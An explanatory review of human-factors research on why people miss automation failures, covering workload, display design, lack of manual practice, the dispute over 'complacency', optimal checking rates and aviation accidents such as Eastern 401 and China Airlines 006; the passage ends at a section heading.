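# When people monitor automation poorly: workload, ergonomics and lack of manual practice

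## What monitoring an automated system involves and how it is measured

Monitoring an automated system means watching for failures while a machine does a task, and correcting them. Airline pilots do it whenever the autopilot is flying, and so do air traffic controllers, power-plant operators, drivers using cruise control and people who supervise AI agents. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined monitoring closely since the 1980s, partly because of accidents in which a crew did not notice that an automatic device had stopped doing what they expected. People often monitor well, but they tend to do it badly when they have too much else to do, when the equipment and working conditions suit them poorly, and when the automation does so much that they get little practice at the task.

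### From operator to supervisor

The US National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter in a report on air traffic control, defines automation as a device or system that partly or fully accomplishes a function that a person previously carried out. On this definition, what counts as automation changes over time. An autopilot counts, but a car's electric starter motor, which replaced a hand crank, no longer does, because people no longer think of turning the engine over as a person's job. Researchers commonly extend the definition to functions that a person could carry out, even if no one ever has.

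Automation also comes in degrees. The engineer Thomas Sheridan set out a scale of ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, and at the seventh, it acts first and informs the person afterwards. The step from the fifth level to the sixth matters a good deal for monitoring, because an inattentive operator delays the work up to the fifth level but lets errors through from the sixth.

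Designers keep a person in automated systems because no one can build a complex system that never fails, or foresee every situation it will meet, and the National Research Council expected people to cope better with the unforeseen. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge pointed out that this approach can leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. She sorted them into two kinds: checking that the automatic system is working correctly, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it is not. Sheridan lists five tasks for a supervisor, as reproduced in White's *A Qualitative Systems Dynamic Model of Human Monitoring of Automated systems*: planning the work, programming the computer, monitoring it for failures, intervening in emergencies and learning from experience.

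When an automated system fails, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and then correct the system or take control. People can manage one of these steps and not the next. Studies of airline pilots in the 1990s, summarised by the National Research Council, found that even experienced crews had gaps in their knowledge of the flight management system, the computer that handles navigation and much of the flight path. A pilot with such gaps may see at once that the aircraft is behaving oddly but not know why. Research on monitoring is mainly concerned with detection, because operators cannot diagnose a failure or take over until they have noticed it.

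### Scoring the monitor

In a typical experiment, a volunteer works at a simulator while researchers make the automation fail at unpredictable moments. The main measure is the detection rate, the share of failures the volunteer notices within the time allowed. Researchers also record the response time, from the start of a failure to the volunteer's report of it, and false alarms, the volunteer's reports of failures that didn't happen. (The term "false alarm" can also mean a warning device sounding for no reason.) These measures are hard to interpret without a baseline, which is usually the performance of the same person, or a similar person, doing the task by hand.

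An invented example shows how the scores work together. Suppose an operator has to keep the water in a tank at a steady level. In one session she works the pump herself, and in another she watches a controller do it. A valve sticks 20 times in each session, and she has ten seconds to report it each time. The researchers also score 200 intervals in which nothing is wrong.

| | Pump worked by hand | Pump automated |
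|---|---|---|
| Faults reported within ten seconds | 16 of 20 (80%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Average response time | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| False alarms | 10 of 200 (5%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |

Her detection rate has fallen by 35 percentage points, which looks like a plain case of worse monitoring. Her false alarms have fallen too, though, and that changes the reading. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for such data, separates how well a person can tell a fault from normal running from how willing she is to report one. The measure of the first is d′ (read "d-prime"), which equals z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Here d′ comes to about 2.5 in both sessions. The operator can tell faults from normal running about as well as before, but she wants stronger evidence before she speaks up. Had her false alarms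 stayed at 10, d′ would have dropped to about 1.5, and the right conclusion would have been that she was no longer picking up the signs. (An estimate that rests on one false alarm is fragile: a second would bring d′ down to 2.2.)

The detection rate also depends on the time limit. If she noticed four more faults between ten and twenty seconds after they began, a twenty-second limit would raise her detection rate with automation from 45% to 65%. The sensible limit is the time a fault takes to cause harm, which can be very short. White cites the crash of an Airbus A330 on a test flight in June 1994, which the crew could allegedly have avoided by responding four seconds earlier. Average response times also leave out the worst cases, because they cover only the failures that the operator noticed.

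In a 1993 flight simulation, which White describes, volunteers detected about 70% of engine malfunctions under manual control and substantially fewer under automation. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) similarly reports that people responded more slowly to the monitoring task under full automation than under partial automation. But their tracking, the steering part of the job, was least accurate when they did it by hand. Automation can therefore improve performance on the automated task while making monitoring worse in the same session, and a single score for overall performance would hide this.

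Some researchers measure monitoring directly by recording where people look. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews several such studies, in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task. However, gaze is an imperfect measure of attention. When two research teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, operators still missed failures.

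Questionnaires measure behaviour less directly. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten questions on attitudes to automation and gave them to 475 people online. Answers to the monitoring questions correlated with how often people said they would check a machine in imagined scenarios (|r| = 0.42). They accounted for about 18% of the variation in these predictions, which people made without an actual machine to watch.

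Accident and incident records can't be used to calculate how often crews detect automation failures unless there is also a count of the failures they caught without trouble. The National Research Council cites an analysis of reports to a US aviation incident database, in which 77% of the incidents where the analysts suspected overreliance on automation involved a probable failure of monitoring. The analysts had no such count, so the figure shows only that suspected overreliance and probable monitoring failures often appeared together in the reports.

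### Four names for one missed failure

In December 1972 Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 crashed in the Florida Everglades while its crew were checking whether the landing gear had a fault. The autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was descending. According to the National Research Council's account, the instruments showed the descent, and a controller who had noticed the loss of altitude asked the crew an ambiguous question. Nobody in the cockpit realised the aircraft was descending until it was too late. Researchers have four terms, each with a different meaning, that might describe the crew's failure to notice.

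Complacency is monitoring less often than a stated standard requires, so that the operator misses failures or notices them late. If the standard is that one pilot always watches the flight instruments, the crew of Flight 401 did not meet it, whatever their reason.

The crew were absorbed in another problem, so the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on, fits the accident poorly. It would describe a pilot who had watched the altimeter for an hour and slowly become worse at noticing a change.

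Automation bias means using a machine's advice in place of one's own search for information. It would apply if the pilots did not check the altitude because they assumed the autopilot was holding it steady. That is possible, but the sequence of events alone does not prove it. A cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 is a clearer case. Its satellite navigation system failed without any obvious sign, and the crew did not check the other sources of position, which would have shown that the ship was off course.

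The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a system instead of controlling it are slower or worse at detecting problems and taking over. A pilot who holds altitude by hand has to keep reading the altimeter, and so notices a descent while flying. With the autopilot engaged, reading the altimeter becomes an extra task that a busy crew can drop. A pilot who notices the descent late must also rebuild situation awareness before responding, which means knowing the current state of the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) summarises the human factors researcher Mica Endsley's argument that this creates an "automation conundrum": as designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know when they have to take over.

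More than one of these accounts can be true of the same crew. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare how often operators looked with how often they should have, or compare performance early and late in the watch, with and without the machine's advice, or between people monitoring the system and people controlling it. An accident provides almost none of these comparisons, which helps explain why researchers cite the same few crashes as examples of several different failings.

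### The dispute over complacency

Of the four terms, complacency has caused the most argument, partly because the word is an accusation in ordinary speech. Merritt and colleagues find that definitions vary but generally agree on three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than is optimal or than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result.

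The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that complacency is a folk term with no scientific standing. In their view, an investigator who says that a crew missed a failure because of complacency has only relabeled the miss, without describing a process that could produce it. They argued that no evidence could count against this explanation, because the miss itself is the evidence for complacency. They also thought people too easily applied such labels to new settings without testing them there. Dekker and David Woods had earlier made a related criticism of how engineers divide tasks between people and machines.

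Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, three related concepts that their critics had dismissed in the same terms. They argued that each concept rests on a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure each one separately from how well the person performs the task, using behaviour, bodily signs such as heart rate, and people's own ratings. Separate measurement answers the charge of circularity if it is also possible for complacency.

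The reply holds in a laboratory that records eye movements, because a researcher there can establish that an operator looked too seldom without knowing whether she missed anything, and can then test whether people who look less miss more. It is much weaker for accident reports, because investigators usually have no record of where anyone looked and infer the poor monitoring from the crash. Merritt and colleagues make a similar concession. They write that inferring complacency only from an error is "somewhat circular", and they mention the alternative of comparing a person's monitoring rate with an optimal one.

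Someone then has to say what the optimal rate is. If the rule is to glance at a gauge every 30 seconds and a fault shows for only 20 seconds, an operator who follows the rule perfectly will still miss one fault in three, and it would be wrong to call her complacent. The third element of the definition, a missed failure, creates the opposite problem. An operator who ignores the gauge for a whole shift does not count as complacent if nothing fails, though she behaved no better than one who ignored it and missed a failure. For research, it is cleaner to treat infrequent looking as the behaviour and missed failures as a possible effect.

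### The claim about three conditions

The general claim is that people monitor automation poorly under three conditions. The first is high workload, when an operator's tasks together demand a lot of their limited attention. The second is poor ergonomics, a bad fit between human abilities and the displays, controls, tasks and working conditions. The third is highly autonomous automation that leaves the operator little manual experience, meaning practice at doing by hand what the machine now does.

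Parasuraman and his colleagues developed the claim in the 1990s. *Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996, reissued 2018), a chapter he wrote with Mustapha Mouloua, Robert Molloy and Brian Hilburn, starts from the worry about who will watch the computers. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the field's best-known review, Parasuraman and Riley list the factors that affect monitoring as workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and how clearly its indicators show its state. The four who wrote the 1996 chapter returned to the subject with James Ferraro in the opening chapter of a volume edited by Mouloua and Hancock (2020).

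That list only partly matches the three conditions. Workload is on both. Plain indicators are one part of ergonomics. Reliability and consistency are properties of the machine that affect how far people trust it, and they are relevant to all three conditions. Manual practice is missing from the list, but the National Research Council's chapter of the same year says that operators of highly autonomous systems may get so little practice that their skill falls behind the machine's, which leads them to rely on it still more. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) also gave some experimental support for the role of manual practice, finding that people monitored better when the experimenters handed the automated task back to them for a time.

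The 1996 chapter also contains an example, cited by White, that fits poorly with the condition about ergonomics. Airport staff who screened luggage by X-ray at the time had little training, low pay, long hours and poorly presented information, yet they detected more than 90% of the dangerous items. Screeners search the images themselves rather than check a machine's decisions, so their work is closely related to monitoring automation but not an instance of it. Still, the example shows that bad working conditions need not produce a low detection rate.

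## High workload: when other tasks compete for attention

Operators usually have other tasks besides monitoring automation. A pilot watching the autopilot also talks to controllers, manages fuel and looks out for other aircraft, which all draw on the same limited attention. According to the workload explanation, people miss automation failures mostly when other tasks are pressing, and would catch far more of them if they only had to monitor. Much of the evidence comes from one laboratory task, which researchers have used in various forms since about 1990.

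### The flight-simulation task

The task comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that puts simplified versions of several of a pilot's jobs on one screen. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with three jobs, two of which the volunteer does by hand. One is tracking, in which the volunteer uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window. The other is fuel management, in which the volunteer keeps two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps that draw from supply tanks, while the flow rates vary and a pump occasionally stops for a minute.

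The third job is watching four gauges that show temperature and pressure. Each pointer normally wavers around the middle of its scale. Occasionally a pointer shifts away from the middle, which counts as a malfunction. Usually a red light comes on and an automatic routine corrects the fault within four seconds. When the routine fails, there is no red light, and a green "OK" light stays lit. The volunteer then has ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to notice the pointer and press the right key. After that, the program corrects the fault, so a volunteer who misses one suffers no consequences and may never know.

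Sixteen malfunctions occur every ten minutes, or about one every 37 seconds. At the higher of two reliability settings, the routine catches 14 of them (87.5%) and leaves two to the volunteer. At the lower setting, it catches nine (56.25%) and leaves seven.

The volunteers first practised all three jobs by hand, with instructions to give each equal attention. The experimenters then told them that the gauges would be automated, so they should focus on tracking and fuel. They also told the volunteers that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Volunteers who looked at the gauges less than before were therefore partly following instructions.

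### Three tasks or one

In the 1992 report, 24 adults worked at this task for four half-hour sessions. For half of them, the routine's reliability stayed at either the high or the low setting throughout. For the others, it switched between the two settings every ten minutes. Participants in both groups faced an average of 45 failures each over the 100 minutes that the routine was running. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off without warning to imitate a complete breakdown.

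This experiment appears to be the first of two published the next year in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). The group whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while the group whose automation varied in reliability detected 82%. The groups started at a similar level, but differed significantly from the second ten-minute block onwards according to the 1992 report, or from about 20 minutes according to the 1993 paper. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

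The second experiment removed the tracking and fuel management tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people detected nearly all the failures, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability was constant or varied. The two experiments had 40 participants in total, so about 16 must have taken part in this one.

The contrast between 33% and nearly 100% is the best-known evidence that workload matters. The two figures come from separate experiments with different volunteers, but chance differences between the volunteers are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. However, the people who detected 82% of failures also had three tasks to do, so this workload alone did not prevent good monitoring. Detection was poor only when people had both competing tasks and automation that behaved the same way all the time.

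Parasuraman and his colleagues explained this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people often form a fixed view of something when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again in the same form strengthens that view. A volunteer whose automation never changes decides early on how good it is and stops checking. If it keeps changing, she has a reason to keep checking. On this account, a busy operator relies on her settled opinion of the machine because checking would take time from her other tasks. An operator with no other tasks can hold the same opinion and still watch the gauges.

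Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in tracking or fuel management between the constant-reliability group and the group that was still watching the gauges closely. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the other tasks drew attention away from the gauges, because a group that had moved its effort to those tasks should have done better at them. The scores may have been too coarse to show a small gain, since a glance at a gauge takes a fraction of a second and each group had only 12 people. People may also have been looking at the gauges without taking in what they showed. The detection scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right, which is one reason later researchers recorded eye movements.

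### A single failure in half an hour

Real automation rarely fails as often as the automation in the laboratory, where even the most reliable version failed twice in ten minutes. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the automation fail only once in each 30-minute session. They divided 36 people into three groups. One group monitored the gauges while also doing the tracking and fuel management tasks, another monitored only the gauges, and the third did a simple visual monitoring task.

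| Group | Detection in manual practice | Detection in the automated session | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges with two manual tasks | 83% | 58% | −25 points |
| Gauges alone | 100% | 88% | −12 points |
| Simple visual task | 83% | 42% | −41 points |

People with three tasks missed the failure in about four out of ten sessions, while people who had only the gauges to monitor missed it in about one out of eight. This agrees with the 1993 result and extends it to automation that almost always works. People were also less likely to catch a failure late in a session than early in one, which is consistent with declining vigilance.

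The table shows less clearly whether workload especially harms the monitoring of automation. The people with three tasks were already 17 points behind during practice, when they did everything by hand, and were 30 points behind in the automated session. Only about 13 points of that gap, therefore, might be due to the combination of automation and workload.

With only 12 people in a group, each person accounts for about eight points in the practice scores. A score of 88% is impossible for 12 people with one session each, so each of them presumably did two, and 13 points would be about three sessions out of 24. The practice scores are also in some doubt, because 83% in two groups of 12 means that four people missed the practice signal, but an online extract from the paper mentions two out of 24.

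The largest fall was in the group with no other task competing for their attention. These volunteers still missed more than half of the failures. A dull task can evidently impair monitoring as much as a busy one, so cutting an operator's workload could make her monitoring worse if it leaves her with too little to keep her attention.

### Changing the load directly

A more direct test puts the same people under both high and low workload, so that differences between people cannot explain the result. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) did this in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* with 96 participants, far more than in the studies of the 1990s. Each participant watched three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants were worse at detecting failures under high workload.

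In the same experiment, participants overlooked the automation's misses (real problems it did not flag) about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm points the operator to something she can check, but to catch a miss she has to search without a prompt, and a busy person has most reason to put off that kind of search.

Workload harms some parts of a job more than others, as *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) shows for a similar set of tasks. The researchers raised the load from low to moderate to high while people did tracking, resource management, gauge monitoring and a communications task. Tracking became less accurate at each step, with a large drop at the second (d = −0.99, or about one standard deviation). Gauge monitoring became slightly more accurate, but people responded to the gauges more slowly at each step (d =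 0.37, then 0.69).

The study examined multitasking and did not directly test whether people catch a machine's failures. However, it suggests that pressure can delay detection before preventing it. When the time limit is as short as the ten seconds in the 1993 task, a delay of a few seconds can turn a detection into a miss.

After detecting a problem, people may also have to take the task back from the machine. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants who reported a higher workload than others were less accurate after taking over from highly automated systems. The paper contrasts this with the common view that such systems cause trouble by leaving people with too little to do. An earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues had not found this link between workload and accuracy. The correlation also doesn't show that workload caused the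 errors, since people who struggle with a task for some other reason are also likely to rate it as demanding.

If competing tasks are the cause, removing some of them should help. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in another experiment in their 1992 report, with 24 young adults in four groups of six. In three groups, the computer took over one of the three jobs for ten minutes and then gave it back, repeating the cycle four times. The fourth group had no automation. People responded faster to the gauges when the computer did the tracking or the fuel management. Their accuracy also rose, though the gain fell just short of statistical significance (p < .06).

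This supports the workload explanation, because nothing about the gauges had changed. But the gain in accuracy from automated tracking faded with practice, probably because the three jobs had become less demanding. Volunteers also had to supervise whichever job was automated. The experimenters built occasional oddities into the automation, such as a slow drift of the tracking target, and asked volunteers afterwards what they had noticed. Volunteers reported 50% of the oddities in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management.

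Adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to the situation, has since become a research field of its own. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 in a meta-analysis and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. One would expect gains of roughly this size if workload is one of several causes of poor monitoring, although the pooled outcomes cover much more than the detection of automation failures. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) recommend going further and tracking several measures of each operator's state in real time, so that the system can offer help suited to that person.

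### An experiment that found almost no loss

Before any of these studies, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked for complacency and largely failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) asked 40 students to watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labelled with its altitude, moved along two flight paths. The students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, and then decide whether they were going to collide. They also had to report when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude.

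Half of the students had a computer aid that alerted them to aircraft at the same altitude. By design, it missed two of the 24 events it was meant to detect. Both were real conflicts, one in the first half-hour and the other near the end. Thackray and Touchstone expected the students to rely on the aid increasingly and therefore to miss these conflicts too.

The students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 events it missed (two for each of 20 people), or 87.5%. Those without it detected 36 of the same 40 events, or 90%. Both groups' undetected events all came in the last half-hour.

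Students with the aid did respond more slowly to the early failure, taking 28.2 seconds on average compared with 14.1 for those without it, a significant difference. On the late failure the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was not significant. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. The aid therefore slowed responses at the start of the session, when Thackray and Touchstone least expected it to.

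The researchers suggested that motivation explained the high detection rate. They had told students with the aid that backing it up was an important part of their job, and in their experience students took these simulations seriously and often seemed to see themselves as real controllers. The two groups also rated their effort and attentiveness similarly. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because no group had the aid without the instruction to back it up.

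Other differences from the 1993 experiment probably mattered too. The students had no separate manual task such as steering. Looking for the three Xs drew their eyes to the labels that showed the altitudes, which helped them monitor the aid, whereas tracking and fuel management in the earlier experiment had drawn people's eyes away from the gauges. The students also had 90 seconds to respond, and many of the detections in both groups would have counted as misses under a ten-second limit.

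The null result therefore fits the workload account fairly well and counts against the broader idea that people become inattentive whenever a machine is helping them. Thackray and Touchstone warned that two hours in a laboratory could not establish what controllers would do with an aid that almost never failed. They thought that finding out might require long field studies with deliberately introduced failures.

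### Gauges in plain view, and pilots at the controls

In the early experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks in the middle, so people might have missed failures simply because the gauges were out of the way. In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre and repeated the experiment with 12 non-pilots. Monitoring was still poor when the routine's reliability was constant, and better when it varied. They again found no sign that people were trading performance on one task for performance on another.

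This is good evidence that the effect also occurs with a central display, but six people per condition is too few to estimate its size well. Singh and colleagues concluded that a central position cannot prevent these monitoring failures. It might still reduce them, and a fair test would compare a group with central gauges to a group with side gauges in the same experiment.

Most of the volunteers in this research had never flown an aircraft, but Galster and Parasuraman (2001), in *Evaluation of Countermeasures for Performance Decrements Due to Automated-Related Complacency in IFR-Rated General Aviation Pilots*, tested private and commercial pilots qualified to fly by instruments. While flying a simulator, the pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions when an automated system monitored the engines than when they did so themselves.

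Experience with aircraft evidently does not remove the problem. But the pilots were busy flying in both conditions, so the comparison shows only how much the automation hurt their performance at one level of workload. To find out whether pilots cope better than novices as workload rises, researchers would need to vary the workload for both groups.

### Work that people add for themselves

In all of these experiments, the researchers set the volunteers' workload. Outside the laboratory, people often choose their own, and automation gives them the opportunity to take on other tasks. Partially automated driving systems, for example, steer and control speed but require the driver to supervise them. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and take up other activities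 when such a system was engaged.

A designer might automate steering to lower the driver's workload and leave more attention for the road. If the driver uses that attention to answer messages, her total workload may be as high as before, with less of it devoted to driving. Measuring only the workload from driving would not show this.

When workload is high, operators may also stop keeping track of how well the automation is doing and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests this possibility. The participants' only task was to classify vessels with an automated aid, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to workplaces where operators have several tasks. The idea is a conjecture, since the study did not vary workload, but it fits the 1993 results. Researchers could test it by making the automation less reliable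 during a busy spell. If the idea is right, operators should go on trusting the automation as much as before for a while after the work has eased off.

### Eastern Air Lines 401

Two airline accidents investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) often serve as examples of what happens when a busy crew stops watching.

The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in the Everglades killed 101 of the 176 people on board, including two who died more than a week later. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) describes the flight's last eight minutes almost second by second.

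| Time on 29 December 1972 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:34:05 | The crew tell the Miami tower that the light for the nose landing gear has not come on |
| 23:36:04 | At 2,000 feet, the captain tells the first officer, who is flying, to engage the autopilot |
| 23:37:24 | The aircraft drops 100 feet, and a nose-up movement stops the descent |
| 23:38:34 | The captain tells the second officer, for the second time, to go below and check the gear by eye |
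| 23:38:56 to 23:41:05 | The captain and first officer discuss how the light fitting might have jammed |
| 23:40:38 | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet from its selected altitude, and nobody comments |
| 23:41:40 | A controller who has just seen a reading of 900 feet asks how things are coming along |
| 23:42:05 | The first officer remarks that they have done something to the altitude |
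| 23:42:12 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The crew had 94 seconds between the chime and the impact, more than nine times as long as volunteers had in the gauge experiments. The night was clear but moonless, so the crew could see little outside that would have shown the descent. The NTSB said the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes, and that preoccupation with the landing-gear light had distracted them.

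The total workload was probably not high, even though this sounds like the workload effect. The aircraft was supposed to be flying level in good weather, and an airline maintenance specialist was in the cockpit helping the three crew members. The four of them had enough attention to look into a faulty light and also watch the altimeter, but they had all become absorbed in the light. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later account of the accident, cites an improper division of duties alongside the failure to monitor the flight path.

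The distinction matters for prevention. If the crew had too much work, the remedy is to reduce it or add another person. If nobody had the job of flying the aircraft, an additional person might only have joined the discussion about the light, as the maintenance specialist did. A rule that one pilot must always watch the instruments would address that problem without reducing the total work.

The post-mortem also found a tumour pressing on the captain's right occipital lobe, a part of the brain that processes vision. The statement of probable cause does not mention it. Even if the tumour impaired his sight, it could not explain why the first officer missed the descent.

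### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its number 4 engine lost power. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the flight engineer took out his checklists and tried to restart the engine, while the first officer asked air traffic control for a lower altitude and the captain tried to stop the loss of airspeed.

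With one engine out on the right, the aircraft tended to swing and roll that way. The autopilot did not use the rudder, so it could resist only with the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll. As the aircraft slowed, the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose more quickly. The aircraft rolled further to the right, entered cloud and went into a dive. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

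The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It listed his over-reliance on the autopilot after the engine lost thrust as a contributing factor.

This crew had more to do than the crew of Flight 401. They had an engine failure, falling speed and a radio call to make, all at once. But the autopilot did not fail in the way the laboratory routine did. It was still working when the captain switched it off, although it could not fully compensate for the uneven thrust. He did not recognise in time what the aircraft was doing or how little the autopilot could do about it. That is harder to notice than a pointer in the wrong place, because he also needed to know that the autopilot would not use the rudder.

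Tiredness is a rival explanation. The upset came almost ten hours into the flight, at about 2:15 a.m. Taipei time. *Case Study China Airlines 006*, on the flying website Code7700, reports that the NTSB discussed the captain's jet lag but did not name it as a cause, and questions that judgement.

Investigators can establish what information the crew had, what the crew were doing and how long they had to act. They can also rule out some explanations, such as the idea that the crew of Flight 401 had no warning, because a chime sounded. But they cannot separate the effects of workload and fatigue on Flight 006, because either would have made the captain slow to recognise the roll, and he flew the aircraft only once under those conditions.

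## Whether looking away from reliable automation is a mistake

The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in "Attention and Complacency" (2000) that missing a failure does not prove an operator should have watched more closely. An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, and she should look least often at whatever is least likely to need her. She will then miss a failure now and then, even if she divides her attention perfectly.

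### The case for looking away

A person can read only one display at a time, so each check of an automated task takes time from something else. If the automation rarely fails, most checks reveal no problem, so a sensible operator checks it rarely. A failure can then begin and end between two checks, so missing it does not by itself show that the operator did anything wrong. To call her complacent, a researcher has to show that she checked less often than an ideal observer with the same tasks would have. Moray later called an operator who checks too often "sceptical" and one who checks about as often as she should "eutectic".

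Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacent" misplaced the blame. They wrote that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage that the consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*. An example of poor design would be a display that shows faults too briefly for a busy operator to catch.

The step from "rarely fails" to "deserves few looks" needs more care, because it leaves out what a missed failure costs. Some illustrative arithmetic makes the point. Suppose a failure stays visible for W seconds and a look takes L seconds. Each second away from manual work costs c, each missed failure costs C, and failures arrive at a rate of r per second. The operator looks once every T seconds, where T is at least W. Failures start at random moments, so she catches a fraction W/T of them and misses the rest. Her losses per second are then

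rC(1 − W/T) + Lc/T = rC + (Lc − rCW)/T

The first expression adds the cost of missed failures to the cost of looking. The second rearranges that sum to show when looking reduces the total. If rCW is greater than Lc, looking more often lowers the total until she is looking every W seconds and catching every failure. If rCW is smaller, each look adds more to the total than it removes, so she does best never to look.

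If W = 10, L = 1, c = 1 and C = 100, looking is worthwhile when there is one failure every 150 seconds, because rCW is 6.7 and Lc is only 1. It is not worthwhile when there is one failure every 30 minutes, because rCW falls to 0.56. The table shows the total loss from each of three habits over half an hour.

| How often she looks | 12 failures in half an hour | 1 failure in half an hour |
|---|---|---|
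| Every 10 seconds | 180 | 180 |
| Every 20 seconds | 690 | 140 |
| Never | 1,200 | 100 |

The break-even point is one failure about every 17 minutes. The rule is all or nothing only because the example assumes that every second away from the manual work does the same harm. A driver can glance down for a second at almost no risk but cannot safely do it every other second, so in practice the best rate of checking the automation is usually between the two extremes.

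If a miss does more harm, looking can be worthwhile even when failures are rare. At C = 1,000, it is worthwhile with one failure every 30 minutes (5.6 against 1). At C = 1,000,000, which is closer to the ratio between the harm of a plane crash and that of a moment's inattention to something else, it is worthwhile even if the machine fails only once in 116 days of continuous running. High reliability alone therefore does not justify looking away, because the decision depends on the failure rate multiplied by the harm of a miss.

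This limits how far the argument excuses the crew of Flight 401. A glance at the altimeter takes about a second, and they were flying at 2,000 feet in the dark. An ideal observer would have checked the altimeter under almost any assumption about how often autopilots disengage.

### Odds that operators do not know

To follow the formula, an operator would need values for r and C, and she rarely has either. Suppose she has watched a machine for 100 hours without seeing a failure. If the true rate were three failures per 100 hours, she would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing none. Her experience is therefore compatible with anything from a failure every 33 hours to no failures ever, and the right amount of looking could vary greatly across that range. Her count is also biased because it omits the failures she missed.

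The harm from missing a fault is just as uncertain. The same fault may be harmless or fatal, depending on the weather, the traffic and whether a colleague or a second alarm catches it.

People who work around rare dangers do seem to judge the odds from a handful of uneventful experiences. Aerossurance describes a near miss on the railway near Doncaster in May 2015. A team had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were still running, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. No automation was involved, but the error in estimating r is the same. One uneventful walk is very little evidence about a danger that might occur on one walk in a thousand. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, would drop the word "complacency" for such cases and ask whether the people misjudged the risk or understood and accepted it. The distinction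 is useful because better information could help people who misjudged the risk but may not help those who accepted it.

SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopaedia, reports a more radical objection from critics. They say that no one can rigorously define how often a person supervising a complex system should optimally look at it, so no one can establish that an operator looked too rarely. That is too strong as a general rule. An investigator does not need the exact optimum if every plausible value of r and C gives a rate well above the operator's, as on Flight 401. Many cases are closer, though, and in those the critics are right that the verdict depends on numbers nobody has.

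Researchers can at least observe how often someone looks at a gauge. Dekker and Hollnagel, who dismissed complacency as a folk term, wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance, and the rate of looking is one of these.

### An ideal rate for the gauge task

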